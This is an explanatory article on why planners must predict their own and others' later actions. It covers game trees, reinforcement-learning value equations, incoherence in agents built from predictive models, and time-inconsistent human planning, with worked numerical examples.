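# Self-models and other-models in planning: why planners predict their own later actions and those of others

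## What planning, self-models and other-models are

Planning is choosing an action by working out what would follow from each alternative. People plan when they book flights, and programs plan when they play board games. Some consequences of an action depend on physics or rules, while others depend on what other people and the planner do next. Anyone who looks more than one move ahead has to predict both other people's actions and their own. AI researchers call whatever a planner uses to predict others' behaviour an agent model or opponent model, and some use "self-model" for whatever it uses to predict its own. They disagree about how much these models have to contain. On some accounts, a simple assumption such as "everyone will play the best move" is enough, while on others a planner has to understand itself and everyone else as having beliefs and goals.

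### A game with three moves

Ruth and Ben play a game for money. Ruth goes first. She can stop, which gives each of them 2, or continue. If she continues, Ben can end the game, which gives Ruth 1 and him 3, or pass the turn back. If he passes, Ruth makes the last move. She can keep the pot, which gives her 6 and Ben nothing, or split it, which gives them 4 each.

Ruth knows from the rules that stopping is worth 2. Continuing brings her 1, 4 or 6, depending on what Ben does and perhaps on what she does after that. To work out which, she has to start from the last move. Assume that both players care only about their own money and know this about each other. At the last move, Ruth would keep the pot because she prefers 6 to 4. Ben would therefore get nothing by passing, so on his move before that he would end the game and take 3. This makes continuing worth 1 to Ruth, so she stops.

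Game theorists call this method backward induction. A player works out the last moves first, then treats them as "given future actions" (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003, *Game Theory*) when working out the earlier ones. Where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the method is also called minimax. Ruth treats her own last move the same way as Ben's reply, as a fact she has to take into account before she can evaluate her current move.

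Now suppose that Ruth will split the pot when her turn comes, and that Ben knows this. Passing is worth 4 to him, which is more than the 3 he would get otherwise, so he passes. Only the assumption about what Ruth will do later has changed.

| Assumption about the later moves | Value of continuing | Better first move |
|---|---|---|
| Each player takes the most money available | 1 | Stop |
| Ruth will split, and Ben expects her to | 4 | Continue |
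| Ben passes by mistake, and Ruth keeps the pot | 6 | Continue |
| Both toss a coin | 3 | Continue |

Ruth could leave the later moves open and draw every one of them, but the complete tree would not rank her first moves. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a planner's predictive model as roughly this kind of tree, in which each action of the agent leads to the results of every action its environment could take in reply. Ruth would still have a 1, a 4 and a 6 on the same branch. To compare that branch with a sure 2, she would have to take the best of the three, the worst, or some average, or work out which one the players would reach. Each of these requires an assumption about who will do what.

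### The basic terms

An agent is anything that senses its situation, acts on it and has goals. Its policy is a rule that gives its action in each situation, or the probability of each action if it sometimes randomises. Its world model is whatever it uses to predict how its surroundings respond to an action; for Ruth, the rules of the game do that job. Value is the payoff the agent can expect from a situation or an action, given a policy for everything that comes after. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* defines the value of a situation s under a policy π by a formula that comes to this:

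v_π(s) = E_π[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …], starting from s

R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards after one step, two steps and later; γ is a factor, usually a little below 1, that makes distant rewards count for less; and E is an average over everything that might happen. The π under both symbols matters most here. There is no such thing as the value of a situation full stop, only its value if the agent goes on to act in a certain way. (In Ruth's game γ is 1 and the only reward comes at the end.)

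A self-model is whatever an agent uses to predict its own later actions, and an other-model is whatever it uses to predict another agent's actions. Either can be a neural network, a tally of past behaviour, or the optimal-play assumption, which is that every later move will be the best one for the player who makes it. Ruth began with that assumption for both players. Albrecht and Stone's (2018) survey, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, defines models of others almost as broadly, as functions that take some part of the interaction history and return a prediction about the other agent. The prediction may concern the agent's next actions, its goals and plans, or just its general type (such as "aggressive" or "defensive"). A planner can use predicted actions directly in its look-ahead. If it has only a type, it can use a ready-made strategy that works well against that type, without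 any look-ahead.

Some systems act well without planning. They are reactive, meaning that they go from situation to action by a fixed rule. *Other Minds*, a chapter of an online book about intelligence published by Antikythera, discusses DAVE-2, a self-driving system from Nvidia. DAVE-2, which dates from 2016, is a neural network that takes in a camera image and outputs a steering-wheel position. Its training examples left out lane changes and turns, and a human driver took over for those on the road. DAVE-2's policy is all it needs to stay in lane, but gives it no basis for choosing a direction at a T-junction. It has no destination, and it never compares the future in which the car turns left with the one in which it turns right.

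A planner also has a policy, since it does something in each situation. But it chooses its actions by comparing possible futures. This makes its later actions hard to predict, because they depend on planning it has not done yet.

### Three things that go by the name "self-model"

In robotics, "self-model" usually refers to a model of the robot's body, which predicts, for example, where an arm's joints will be after a motor command. *Dual policy as self-model for planning* (Yoo, de la Torre and Yang, 2023) classes such predictions as a specialised part of the world model that covers the robot's own hardware. A robot can have an excellent body model and still be unable to predict which object it will reach for next.

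Yoo and colleagues use "self-model" in a different sense, the planning sense. Their self-model takes in an observation and outputs the actions the agent might take in that situation, which the agent uses when it simulates the future. An agent doesn't need a body to have this kind of self-model, so a chess program can have one.

People also have a concept of themselves as the one who thinks and decides. The essay *Intuitive self models 3 the homunculus* calls this the "Active Self" and discusses it as part of people's mental map of the world. A person's self-concept may well help predict what that person will do, but it can also be badly wrong, and an agent could predict its own next ten moves without any concept of a thinker. Evidence for one of these things is therefore not evidence for the others. Learning the shape of its own limbs, for example, does not teach a robot to predict its own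 decisions.

Even within the planning sense, an agent's model of the world can either include or leave out its own behaviour. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) call an agent "decoupled" if it keeps its own policy outside the world it predicts, as is standard in machine learning, and "embedded" if it treats itself as part of that world. An embedded agent assigns probabilities to its own actions, which they call self-prediction, just as it does to what it will see next.

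### Models that are stored and models that are implicit

When Ruth works backwards, she uses an implicit self-model, meaning that the computation depends on an assumption about the agent's later actions but doesn't store that assumption as a separate item to consult. Her notes contain no description of her, only the instruction "on Ruth's turns, take the larger number", and she predicts her later behaviour by carrying out that instruction.

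Yoo and colleagues built both kinds of self-model for an agent that had to reach a goal inside a box without a predator catching it. To plan, the agent sampled four candidate first actions, then used its self-model to choose every later action in simulations up to four steps deep. One version reused the network that already picked the agent's unplanned actions. The other had a separate network, trained to predict the agent's past actions from what it had observed at the time. The agent reached the goal in about 86% of test episodes with the reused network and about 87% with the separate one, though results varied less with the separate one (a standard deviation of 7 points against 13). An agent that did no planning reached the goal in about 66%. The improvement over that agent comes from planning as a whole, including the world model, so it is weak evidence of how much the self-model contributes.

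The agent in this experiment has no separate component for predicting the predator. Its world model takes in the positions of the agent, goal and predator and predicts the next observation, so it predicts the predator's movements along with everything else. The other-model is therefore part of the world model and can't be removed separately.

At the opposite extreme, a planner can use a stored self-model in place of most of its search. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) analyses Self-AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a self-model and a model of the environment instead of searching a tree of future moves. The paper suggests that human planning is arguably similar, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

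### Three versions of the claim

"Planning requires a model of oneself and of others" can mean at least three things, and they differ a great deal in strength.

The weak claim is that anyone who looks ahead must assume something about later moves, both their own and other people's. The assumption need not be accurate. Ruth satisfies the claim even if she imagines a coin toss at each later move. Continuing then has an expected value of 3, so she continues. But if Ben wants money for himself and expects her to keep the pot, he ends the game, and she gets 1 when she could have had 2.

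That failure is the business of the accuracy claim: a plan is reliable only so far as its assumptions match what the agents will do. Suppose Ruth and Ben have played a hundred rounds in which she continued, and Ruth has kept count. Ben passed in 80 of them, and when he did, she split nine times out of ten. Continuing is then worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 6) = 3.56, and while both players keep their habits that figure is about right. Albrecht and Stone trace this kind of other-model back to "fictitious play", a scheme from 1951 in which each player models the other by the frequencies of past moves. They also give a reason to care about accuracy: programs for games such as chess traditionally planned against a foolproof opponent, and researchers saw that knowing a real player's limitations could bring better results. (Accuracy matters only where it changes the choice, of course. Any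 estimate above 2 would have had Ruth continue.)

Ruth's tallies contain nothing about what Ben wants or thinks, or about what she wants herself. The strong claim is that a planner needs this information because it must represent itself as an agent, and others as agents with beliefs and goals. Psychologists call predicting people by their beliefs and goals theory of mind, and the classic test of it is a puppet scene. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the experimenter asks a child where Sally will look. Children tend to get this wrong until somewhere between the ages of two and a half and four. Ruth faces an equivalent test when she and Ben learn that the next round is their last. Going by her tallies, she should still continue. But if she has been splitting only to keep Ben's trust for later rounds, and Ben suspects this, he will now expect her to keep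 the pot, and he will end the game. If Ruth can work that out, she will stop and take her 2.

Theory of mind can therefore help a planner, but the strong claim is that a planner needs it. Antikythera's *Many Worlds*, a later chapter of the same book, makes this claim, describing planning for one's own future as "necessarily a theory-of-mind exercise". Its example is the couple in the film *Before Sunrise*, who agree to meet on a station platform in six months. Nobody could use physics to predict that both will be there, but each of them can predict it fairly well by thinking about what they both want and will remember to do.

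It is a good example, but *Other Minds* also contains a good counterexample. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, looks as far ahead as it can and carries out strategies that take many turns, yet according to the chapter it has no model of its opponent's psychology and no sense of a self. It can plan without them because the board shows both players everything that matters and because it can assume that its opponent will play as well as possible. The couple on the platform can't see everything that matters, because what they do in six months depends on what they will want and believe by then. "Necessarily" can therefore apply at most to planners in their position, and even there someone would have to show that no tally or trained network could predict as well.

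Animals are harder to classify. *Portia*, a jumping spider that eats other spiders, plucks at its prey's web to imitate a trapped insect. Antikythera takes this as a sign that the spider models its prey's state of mind. The same chapter reports that the spiders learn by trial and error which signals work on which species, but they could do this by keeping a tally of what worked, without modeling the prey's mind.

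Much of the argument in this area comes from some people defending one version of the claim while others attack a different one. One person draws a game tree, shows that the value of a move depends on later moves, and concludes that planners need a self. Another points to a Go program that plans superbly without one. The tree supports the weak claim and the program is evidence against the strong one, so the two examples are compatible. Loose wording adds to the confusion. Noema's *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence* describes intelligence as involving statistical modelling of the future, "including one's own future actions", which may sound like the strong claim, though Ruth's tallies would satisfy it. Yoo and colleagues write that an agent with only a few possible actions can plan by sampling them at random, "without a self-model". They mean, correctly, that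 it needs no separate component to propose actions. But an agent that samples sequences at random and picks the best one is still predicting its own later behaviour, because it assumes that it will carry that sequence through.

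## Why the value of a move depends on one's own later moves

The argument for the weak claim is short:

1. A planner chooses a move for its consequences.
2. Those consequences usually depend on later moves.
3. Some of the later moves are the planner's own.
4. So the planner cannot evaluate the move without some view of what it will do later.

The word "usually" is needed because a planner can sometimes choose without predicting its own later moves. If stopping had given Ruth 7 instead of 2, she could have stopped without asking what she would do on her last turn, since continuing never brings her more than 6. A player making the final move of a game also has no later moves to predict. In other cases the planner does need a view of its later moves, though that view can be as crude as Ruth's coin toss.

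The argument also applies outside games. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, discusses someone deciding whether to phone their mother on Mother's Day. A kind call would be best, an email second best and a cruel call worst, and past calls suggest that this one would turn cruel. On one view of rational choice, which White links to the philosopher Frank Jackson, the person should pick the option with the highest expected value, given how likely they are to do each thing later. Suppose the kind call is worth 10, the email 4 and the cruel call −10. Phoning is then the better choice only if the chance of staying kind is above 70%.

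### Two equations for value

So far, value has meant the payoff an agent can expect under a given policy π. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, also has a second definition: the highest value that any policy could achieve. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, give both. For the value Q of taking action a in situation s, with γ set to 1, they come to this:

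Fixed policy: Q^π(s, a) = E[ r + Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) Q^π(s′, a′) ]

Best policy: Q*(s, a) = E[ r + max_a′ Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation at the agent's next turn, and a′ is an action it could take there. E averages over the possible next situations, so it already includes any opponent's replies. The two equations differ only in how they treat a′. The fixed-policy equation weights each next action by π(a′ | s′), the predicted probability that the agent will take it, while the best-policy equation takes the maximum over next actions.

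Taking the maximum still involves a self-model, because it gives the same result as predicting with certainty that the agent will always choose the best action, which is the optimal-play assumption. The two equations agree if the agent does play this way. Otherwise, Q* is what the move would be worth to a better player.

### A sacrifice that needs three good moves

Suppose a chess player has a safe move that gives them a 0.6 chance of winning. They could instead sacrifice a rook, which wins if they then find three precise moves and loses if they miss any of them. If they find each precise move with probability p, given that they found the ones before it, the fixed-policy equation values the sacrifice at p³. The sacrifice is better only if p³ is more than 0.6, which means p must be above about 0.843. A player with p = 0.9 should therefore sacrifice (0.9³ = 0.729), while one with p = 0.8 should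 play the safe move (0.8³ = 0.512). The best-policy equation values the sacrifice at 1 for both players.

Players can get this wrong in either direction:

| p the player assumes | Actual p | Choice | Chance of winning | Chance with the other move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | Sacrifice | 0.512 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | Safe move | 0.6 | 0.729 |
| 1 | 0.9 | Sacrifice | 0.729 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | Safe move | 0.6 | 0.512 |

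The overconfident player in the top row loses about 9 percentage points, and the underconfident one in the row below loses about 13. The other two players also misjudge themselves but lose nothing, because their estimates are on the same side of 0.843 as their true values. Longer plans require a higher p. If the sacrifice needed ten precise moves instead of three, p would have to be above 0.95.

A single average may not be enough for an accurate self-model, though, because the value of a move also depends on how the player's mistakes cluster. A player might see the whole combination at once in 80% of games and none of it in the rest. This player also finds 80% of the precise moves overall, but the sacrifice is worth 0.8 to them, not 0.512, so they should play it.

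### Agents that underestimate their later selves

Some AI systems are underconfident, a less familiar mistake than overconfidence. A predictive model learns to continue records of what people or other programs did. It becomes an agent when someone asks it what a successful player would do next, carries out the answer, and asks again. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, argue that such agents will sometimes avoid strategies that need several good moves in a row. They call this problem "predictor-policy incoherence".

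Their example is a card game with three rounds. In each round the player picks a diamond or a heart. Picking three diamonds always wins, and any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time. A player who starts with a diamond and picks a heart later loses. The best strategy is therefore to play three diamonds.

Now suppose a model learns from players who pick at random. Out of 800 games, 400 start with a diamond, and 100 of those win, because a random player has a one-in-four chance of picking the other two diamonds. The other 400 start with a heart, and 200 of those win. So two thirds of the winning games started with a heart, and a model that has learned this perfectly will assign a probability of 2/3 to a heart as the first pick in a winning game.

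An agent that follows the model will therefore usually start with a heart. But if it happens to start with a diamond, it will play a diamond in both remaining rounds, since that is the only way anyone who started with a diamond won. The agent always completes this sequence, so starting with a diamond is worth 1 to it and starting with a heart is worth ½. It tends to start with a heart because its first-move probabilities come from random players, who don't always complete the sequence.

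The algebra shows where the wrong prediction gets in. Write R = 1 for a win. By Bayes' rule, the agent's new policy is

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) × p_old(R = 1 | s, a)

The last factor is a fixed-policy value, the chance of winning after action a if the old policy makes all the later moves. But the agent will choose those moves with the new policy. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, describe this as a mix-up between two questions. The agent needs to know which action leads to a win if it makes the later choices itself, but the model predicts which action leads to a win if the players in the training data make them.

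The chess sacrifice works the same way. Among players with p = 0.8 who try both first moves equally often, only 46% of the winners sacrificed (0.512 / (0.512 + 0.6)). Yet an agent that copied winners at every step would play all three precise moves after sacrificing, because every winner who sacrificed played them.

Douglas and colleagues explain this as a form of confounding, in which a hidden factor makes a correlation misleading. In the training data, a first move is evidence about who is playing. If a few experts and many weak players all start with a diamond, a player who starts with one is probably weak, and the model is right to expect a loss. The same inference is a mistake when the agent itself plays the diamond. A larger model or more data of the same kind would not help, because the model's predictions about the training players are already correct.

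Their remedy is to let the agent play, train the model on the games the agent wins, and repeat. In the card game, the agent's chance of starting with a diamond goes from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9, because each round doubles the odds of the move that wins twice as often. Its chance of winning goes from 2/3 to 3/4, 5/6, 9/10 and 17/18. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process leads to an optimal policy in finite games that end in a win or a loss after a fixed number of moves, as long as the model initially gives every action some probability.

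### How well the remedy has held up

Douglas and colleagues also tried the remedy on tic-tac-toe. They trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on all 255,168 possible games. They then conditioned it on victory, had it play a random opponent, and trained it further on its own games, 10,000 at a time. After two rounds, its average score when moving first had risen from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a draw as half a win. That fits the theory, but training on a stronger player's games might have helped for other reasons.

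They also measured incoherence, the gap between the model's move probabilities with and without conditioning on it winning. In games where the model moved first, this gap shrank from 4.48 to 4.05 and then grew to 4.63. The theory implies only that the gap will shrink in the long run, so this result neither refutes nor supports it.

The follow-up by Karwowski and Douglas gives a clearer result on simpler problems. They generated 140 small random decision problems, with between 4 and 122 situations each, and applied four rounds of re-training to each. They also changed the measure to compare an agent's policy with the values its own later behaviour would produce. As the agents' rewards went up, their incoherence went down, with an average correlation of 0.98. They did not test language models or other sequence models. They suggest chess as a next step, since researchers could calculate the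 exact answers to both of their questions for it.

Their paper also helps to explain why a poor self-model is sometimes harmless. They cite work by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, who found that deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn from rewards, tends to succeed where the best action is the same whether later moves are random or optimal, and to fail where it differs. In the first kind of environment, an agent can expect its later moves to be random and still choose correctly. Across the 140 problems, incoherence was higher where the best action differed more often between the two cases, though the correlation was moderate (0.40).

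Re-training has its own problems when chance plays a large part. Štrupl and colleagues studied algorithms that train an agent on its own behaviour for many goals and deadlines at once. They prove that these algorithms find an optimal policy if every action has a fixed result. If results are partly random, a tiny change in the odds can make the agent's performance change abruptly. An agent that learns from its successes may learn to repeat a move that succeeded only by luck.

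For larger language models the evidence is indirect. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and users often lower the "temperature", which makes likely tokens even likelier. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) shows that this can favour a first token with several fairly likely continuations over one with a single, likelier continuation. Suppose a model can write ab, ba or bb, with relative weights of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.25. The weight of starting with a is then 0.40, and that of starting with b is 0.50. Lowering the temperature by squaring these weights gives 0.16 and 0.25, which increases b's lead. Squaring the weights of whole sequences instead gives 0.16 for a and 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125 for b, so a leads. Low temperature favours b because it adds up the continuations before sharpening them, even though it will sharpen the later choices too. *Scalable Power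 Sampling* (2026) has a similar example in which a model starts by planning 40% of the time and by guessing 60% of the time. A low temperature makes it guess more often, though planning is more likely to lead to the right answer.

Karan and Du's method repeatedly rewrites parts of a text to favour sequences that are likely as a whole. On 500 competition maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter model answered about 50% correctly with ordinary sampling, 69% at low temperature and 75% with their method, which generated roughly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The result is related to predictor-policy incoherence but doesn't test it, because the method favours likely text rather than text that achieves a goal.

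AI companies already train their assistants partly on the assistants' own outputs, and Douglas and colleagues suggest that this may reduce incoherence. The training may at least change how a model responds to its own text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that the assistant version of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B makes more confident predictions when reading its own text than when reading other models' text. The base version, which has had no assistant training, shows no such difference. The experiment did not test whether a model chooses a first step with its own later skill in mind, which is very different from recognising its own text.

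### Can a planner avoid predicting itself?

A planner might avoid having to predict its later choices by fixing the whole sequence of actions in advance. The chess player would compare complete lines of play, see that the sacrifice and the three precise moves win, and commit to all four. If a machine then carries out the moves automatically, the player has no later choices to predict. The player has still filled in the later moves, as the weak claim requires, and the machine ensures that those moves are the ones played. A player who has to carry out the plan in person may forget a move or lose their nerve, so the accuracy claim still applies to them.

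A fixed sequence also can't respond to what the opponent does. Suppose that after the sacrifice the opponent's king goes left or right with equal probability, and that each move needs a different reply. Any fixed sequence is wrong half the time, which gives the sacrifice a value of at most 0.5 and makes the safe move look better. A player who sees where the king goes and then finds the right reply wins every game. Many robot controllers plan a fixed sequence, take only the first step, and then plan again. Such a planner would still play safe here. Like the card-playing agent, it underestimates its later self, because its estimate ignores that it will see the king move before it has to reply.

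Some philosophers object that people should choose their later actions, not predict them. White discusses a version of this from Berislav Marušić, who thinks that people evade responsibility when they look for evidence about what they will do in a matter that is up to them. On Mother's Day, they should simply decide to be kind. White replies that they can't settle the matter by deciding now, because they suspect that they will abandon the decision once they are on the phone. They can admit this and still accept responsibility for whatever they say. (Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that deliberation leaves no room for prediction, but as White notes, their argument covers only the choice a person is making now.)

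The objection is even weaker in the chess example. A player can't find a precise move just by deciding to find it. If they can work out all three moves now and remember them, deciding to play them does help, but by raising p. Intentions are useful partly because people can take them for granted when making further plans. So someone who has chosen their later moves is assuming they will play them, and their plan is only as reliable as their record of sticking to such choices.

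White does think Marušić is partly right. Suppose someone on a cholesterol diet expects to give it up soon, and so eats a pizza today. They may well be right that they'll give it up, but White thinks they are giving in to their weakness instead of managing it. A poor chance of following through isn't always a reason to give up, either. In another example, a man who has committed a serious crime stands outside a police station, knowing that if he went in, he would probably walk out again without confessing. It may still be right for him to go in, if confessing matters enough. The accuracy claim is about whether a plan will work out as expected, and a plan can do so even if the prediction behind it doesn't excuse the planner's choice.

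A planner could also look just one step ahead, using a learned value function to score the position after each possible move and picking the move with the highest score. It doesn't explicitly predict its own later moves, but the scores depend on how the value function was trained. After the sacrifice, a function trained on games by players with p = 0.8 will give about 0.51, one trained on games by players with p = 0.9 will give about 0.73, and one trained with the best-policy equation will give 1. The position is the same, so the difference can only come from assumptions about who plays the rest of the game. The scores therefore contain a self-model, which can go out of date. If the planner gets better at finding precise moves but keeps its old value function, it will reject sacrifices that it could now win with.

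A reader commenting on *A case for LLMs as self predictors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an agent with limited computing power can't keep modelling itself and others in ever more detail. At some point it has to use a rough approximation of what it and the others would do, such as a learned value function. Some networks may also compute later moves internally, even when they are used to choose only the next one. According to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing neural network*, probes, which are small models that read a network's internal activity, could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

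The one-step objection holds for a planner whose goal depends only on the result of its next move. A chess program that aims only to have as many pieces as possible after its next move needs no assumptions about its later play. But it will never sacrifice a rook, even if it would be good at finding the three moves that make the sacrifice worthwhile.

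## Planning when one's later self will want something else

A plan can fail even when nobody makes a mistake, because the person who has to carry it out may no longer want what they wanted when they made it. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives an example. If people choose on 1 February between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April, virtually everyone will choose the seven hours. But when 1 April arrives, most people are inclined to put the work off until 15 April, even though this means working an extra hour.

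One explanation is that people give everything in the future less weight than the present, say half as much. In February both jobs are in the future, so they count as 3.5 and 4 hours, and the shorter one is better. On 1 April the seven hours count in full, while the eight hours still count as 4.

### Which plans survive

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when people will keep to a plan they are free to revise. He assumed that their circumstances and future tastes turn out as they expected. The answer depends on how they discount the future, or how much less weight they give to something because it is further away.

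Write λ(d) for the weight of something d years away, with λ(0) = 1. Someone who decides in 1956 how to divide their spending between 1957 and 1958 compares λ(1) with λ(2). When they reconsider in 1957, they compare λ(0) with λ(1). They will confirm the original decision only if the ratio is the same. For this to work with every pair of years, each extra year has to shrink the weight by the same factor k:

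λ(d) = k^d

People can still care more about some dates than others. In Strotz's example, champagne on his birthday may deserve extra weight, but that weight can be the same whenever he thinks about it. People later want to change their plans when the weights depend on a date's distance d in any way other than k^d.

Halving the weight of everything in the future breaks the rule. Next Saturday and the Saturday after both have a weight of ½, so they count equally until next Saturday arrives and its weight doubles. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe such preferences with a factor δ, which discounts steadily as k does, and a factor β, which applies once to everything that isn't immediate. Here, δ = 1 and β = ½. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites experiments suggesting that people and other animals often switch in this way, preferring a larger, later reward while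 both rewards are far off, then choosing the smaller one when it gets close.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute planners

People with such preferences can plan in at least three ways. A naive planner picks the plan that looks best today and assumes that their later self will carry it out. A sophisticated planner predicts what their later self will do and chooses today's action with that in mind. A resolute planner adopts a plan and keeps to it, even when they would otherwise choose something else.

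Strotz described the first two. He thought that people who never notice the problem tend to become "spendthrifts", always planning to save and never doing it. People who do notice can sometimes take the choice away from their later selves, as Odysseus did by having his sailors tie him to the mast. Strotz had his own salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. When people can't bind themselves, he advised them to choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. Resolute choice comes from the philosopher Edward McClennen, whose book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* discusses Strotz's distinction and calls naive choice "myopic".

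Naive and resolute planners both predict that they will do what they now plan to do, but only the resolute planner turns out to be right. Nobody could tell them apart by examining their self-models when they make the plan, because the accuracy of those models depends on what each planner does later.

### Four Saturdays

O'Donoghue and Rabin compare naive and sophisticated planners in two examples. A cinema is showing a mediocre film this Saturday, a good one next Saturday, a great one the week after and a film with Johnny Depp on the fourth Saturday. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. Both planners give future payoffs half the weight of immediate ones.

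In the first example, the planner has to write a report on one of the four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The report will bring the same later benefit whichever Saturday they choose, so only the cost of the missed film matters. Someone who didn't discount the future would write it on the first Saturday, at a cost of 3.

The naive planner compares a cost of 3 today with a cost of 5 next week, which counts as 2.5, so they go to the cinema and plan to write the report next Saturday. That Saturday, the cost is 5 now or 8 a week later, which counts as 4, so they go to the cinema again. On the third Saturday it is 8 now or 13 a week later, which counts as 6.5, so they put the report off once more. On the fourth Saturday they have to write it and miss the best film.

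The sophisticated planner works backwards, as Ruth did in her game with Ben. On the third Saturday they would put the report off, because writing it then would cost 8, while writing it on the fourth would count as only 6.5. Waiting on the second Saturday would therefore mean writing it on the fourth, which again counts as 6.5, so they would rather write it on the second at a cost of 5. On the first Saturday, writing it would cost 3 and writing it a week later counts as only 2.5, so they wait and write it on the second Saturday.

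In the second example, the planner has a voucher for one film and can't afford to see another. A planner who didn't discount the future would wait for the fourth film.

On the first Saturday the naive planner compares a film worth 3 now with one worth 13 later, which counts as 6.5, and waits. They wait on the second Saturday too, because 5 is less than 6.5. On the third Saturday the film is worth 8, which is more than 6.5, so they give in and watch it.

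The sophisticated planner foresees giving in on the third Saturday. On the second Saturday, waiting would therefore bring them a film worth 8, which counts as 4, so they would take the film worth 5 instead. On the first Saturday, waiting would bring them that film worth 5, which counts as 2.5, so they use their voucher on that day's film, worth 3, the worst of the four.

O'Donoghue and Rabin don't include resolute planners, but we can work out from the same numbers what one would do. On the first Saturday, a resolute planner prefers to write the report on the second Saturday and see the film on the fourth, so she plans to do so and then keeps to both plans.

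| Planner | Writes the report | Cost | Sees the film | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't discount | First Saturday | 3 | Fourth Saturday | 13 |
| Naive | Fourth Saturday | 13 | Third Saturday | 8 |
| Sophisticated | Second Saturday | 5 | First Saturday | 3 |
| Resolute | Second Saturday | 5 | Fourth Saturday | 13 |

### When self-knowledge hurts

The sophisticated planner predicts their own behaviour perfectly in both examples. This leaves them 8 better off than the naive planner with the report, but 5 worse off with the films. The loss doesn't refute the accuracy claim, since the planner's predictions were correct. But people can correctly predict that they will behave badly, and the prediction can give them a reason to do so sooner.

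In both examples the sophisticated planner acts earlier than the naive one, because knowing what they will do later makes waiting look worse. This helps planners who are tempted to wait but harms those who are tempted to act. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when a one-off task has its costs up front, sophisticated planners always do at least as well as naive ones, judged without discounting. When the rewards come first, either kind of planner can do better. For example, a naive planner might end up choosing a tempting option with huge delayed costs, which a sophisticated one would avoid by acting earlier.

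Even a slight preference for the present can do a lot of harm if planners can act on it repeatedly. Suppose planners give the future 90% of the weight they give the present, and the burden of writing a report starts at 3 and rises by 10% a week over 20 Saturdays. Next week's burden always counts as 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of this week's, so the naive planner waits until the last Saturday, when the burden is 18.3. The sophisticated planner writes the report on the second Saturday, when it is 3.3. Now suppose the same numbers are the values of 20 films, one each Saturday, and the planner can see only one. The naive planner holds out until the 19th Saturday and gets 16.7. The sophisticated planner knows that they would give in on the 19th, therefore also on the 18th, and so on back to the first Saturday, when they settle for 3.

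This unravelling depends on the sophisticated planner having no way to influence their later self. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that a second cinema voucher can be enough to give them that influence. Suppose three films, worth 6, 11 and 21, are shown on successive Saturdays, and the planner again halves the value of future films. With one voucher, the sophisticated planner uses it on the first film. With two, they skip the first film and see the other two. They can use only one voucher a week, so if they still have both on the second Saturday, they will have to keep one for the best film. On the first Saturday, they therefore value waiting at (11 + 21)/2 = 16. They value going at only 6 + 11/2 = 11.5, because they would then use the second voucher the following week. The naive planner goes on the first Saturday, expecting to save the second voucher for the best film, but uses it a week too early,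 on the second film.

It is unclear how sophisticated people are. O'Donoghue and Rabin think they are partly sophisticated and partly naive. People join Christmas clubs and pay for stays at "fat farms", which would make no sense if they trusted their later selves completely. But they also keep predicting that they will have more willpower tomorrow. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) points out that this is hard to study from behaviour alone, because an observer who sees only people's actions never sees the plans they abandon.

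Some actions do reveal inconsistent preferences, however. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone who gives future costs and rewards half the weight of immediate ones has to do an activity exactly once, in one of three periods. Doing it in the first period has a cost of 1 and no reward. Doing it in the second brings an immediate reward of 5 and a later cost of 8, and doing it in the third brings a reward of 1 at no cost. A sophisticated planner chooses the first period, even though the third is better, because they know that if they waited they would give in to the second. Nobody with consistent preferences would choose the first period when the third was available, so this choice is evidence of both the inconsistency and the self-prediction.

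This example gives the strong claim some support. To choose well on the first Saturday, the sophisticated planner must predict what their second-Saturday self will want and what that self will expect their third-Saturday self to do. This is second-order theory of mind applied to oneself. Someone who had been through many months of films could make the same predictions from a tally of when they usually went, but a tally wouldn't help the first time, or when someone gives them a second voucher.

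### Professor Procrastinate

The sophisticated planner treats their own later weakness as a fact to plan around. Philosophers disagree about whether people *ought* to do this. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter set out the standard example in 1986. An editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person to do it and has the time, so the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, even though nothing would stop him. The editor would then have no review, which is worse than having one by somebody else.

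Jackson and Pargetter think that Procrastinate ought to decline. They are actualists, who judge an action by what the person would go on to do. Possibilists, who judge it by what the person *could* go on to do, think he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best thing he can do.

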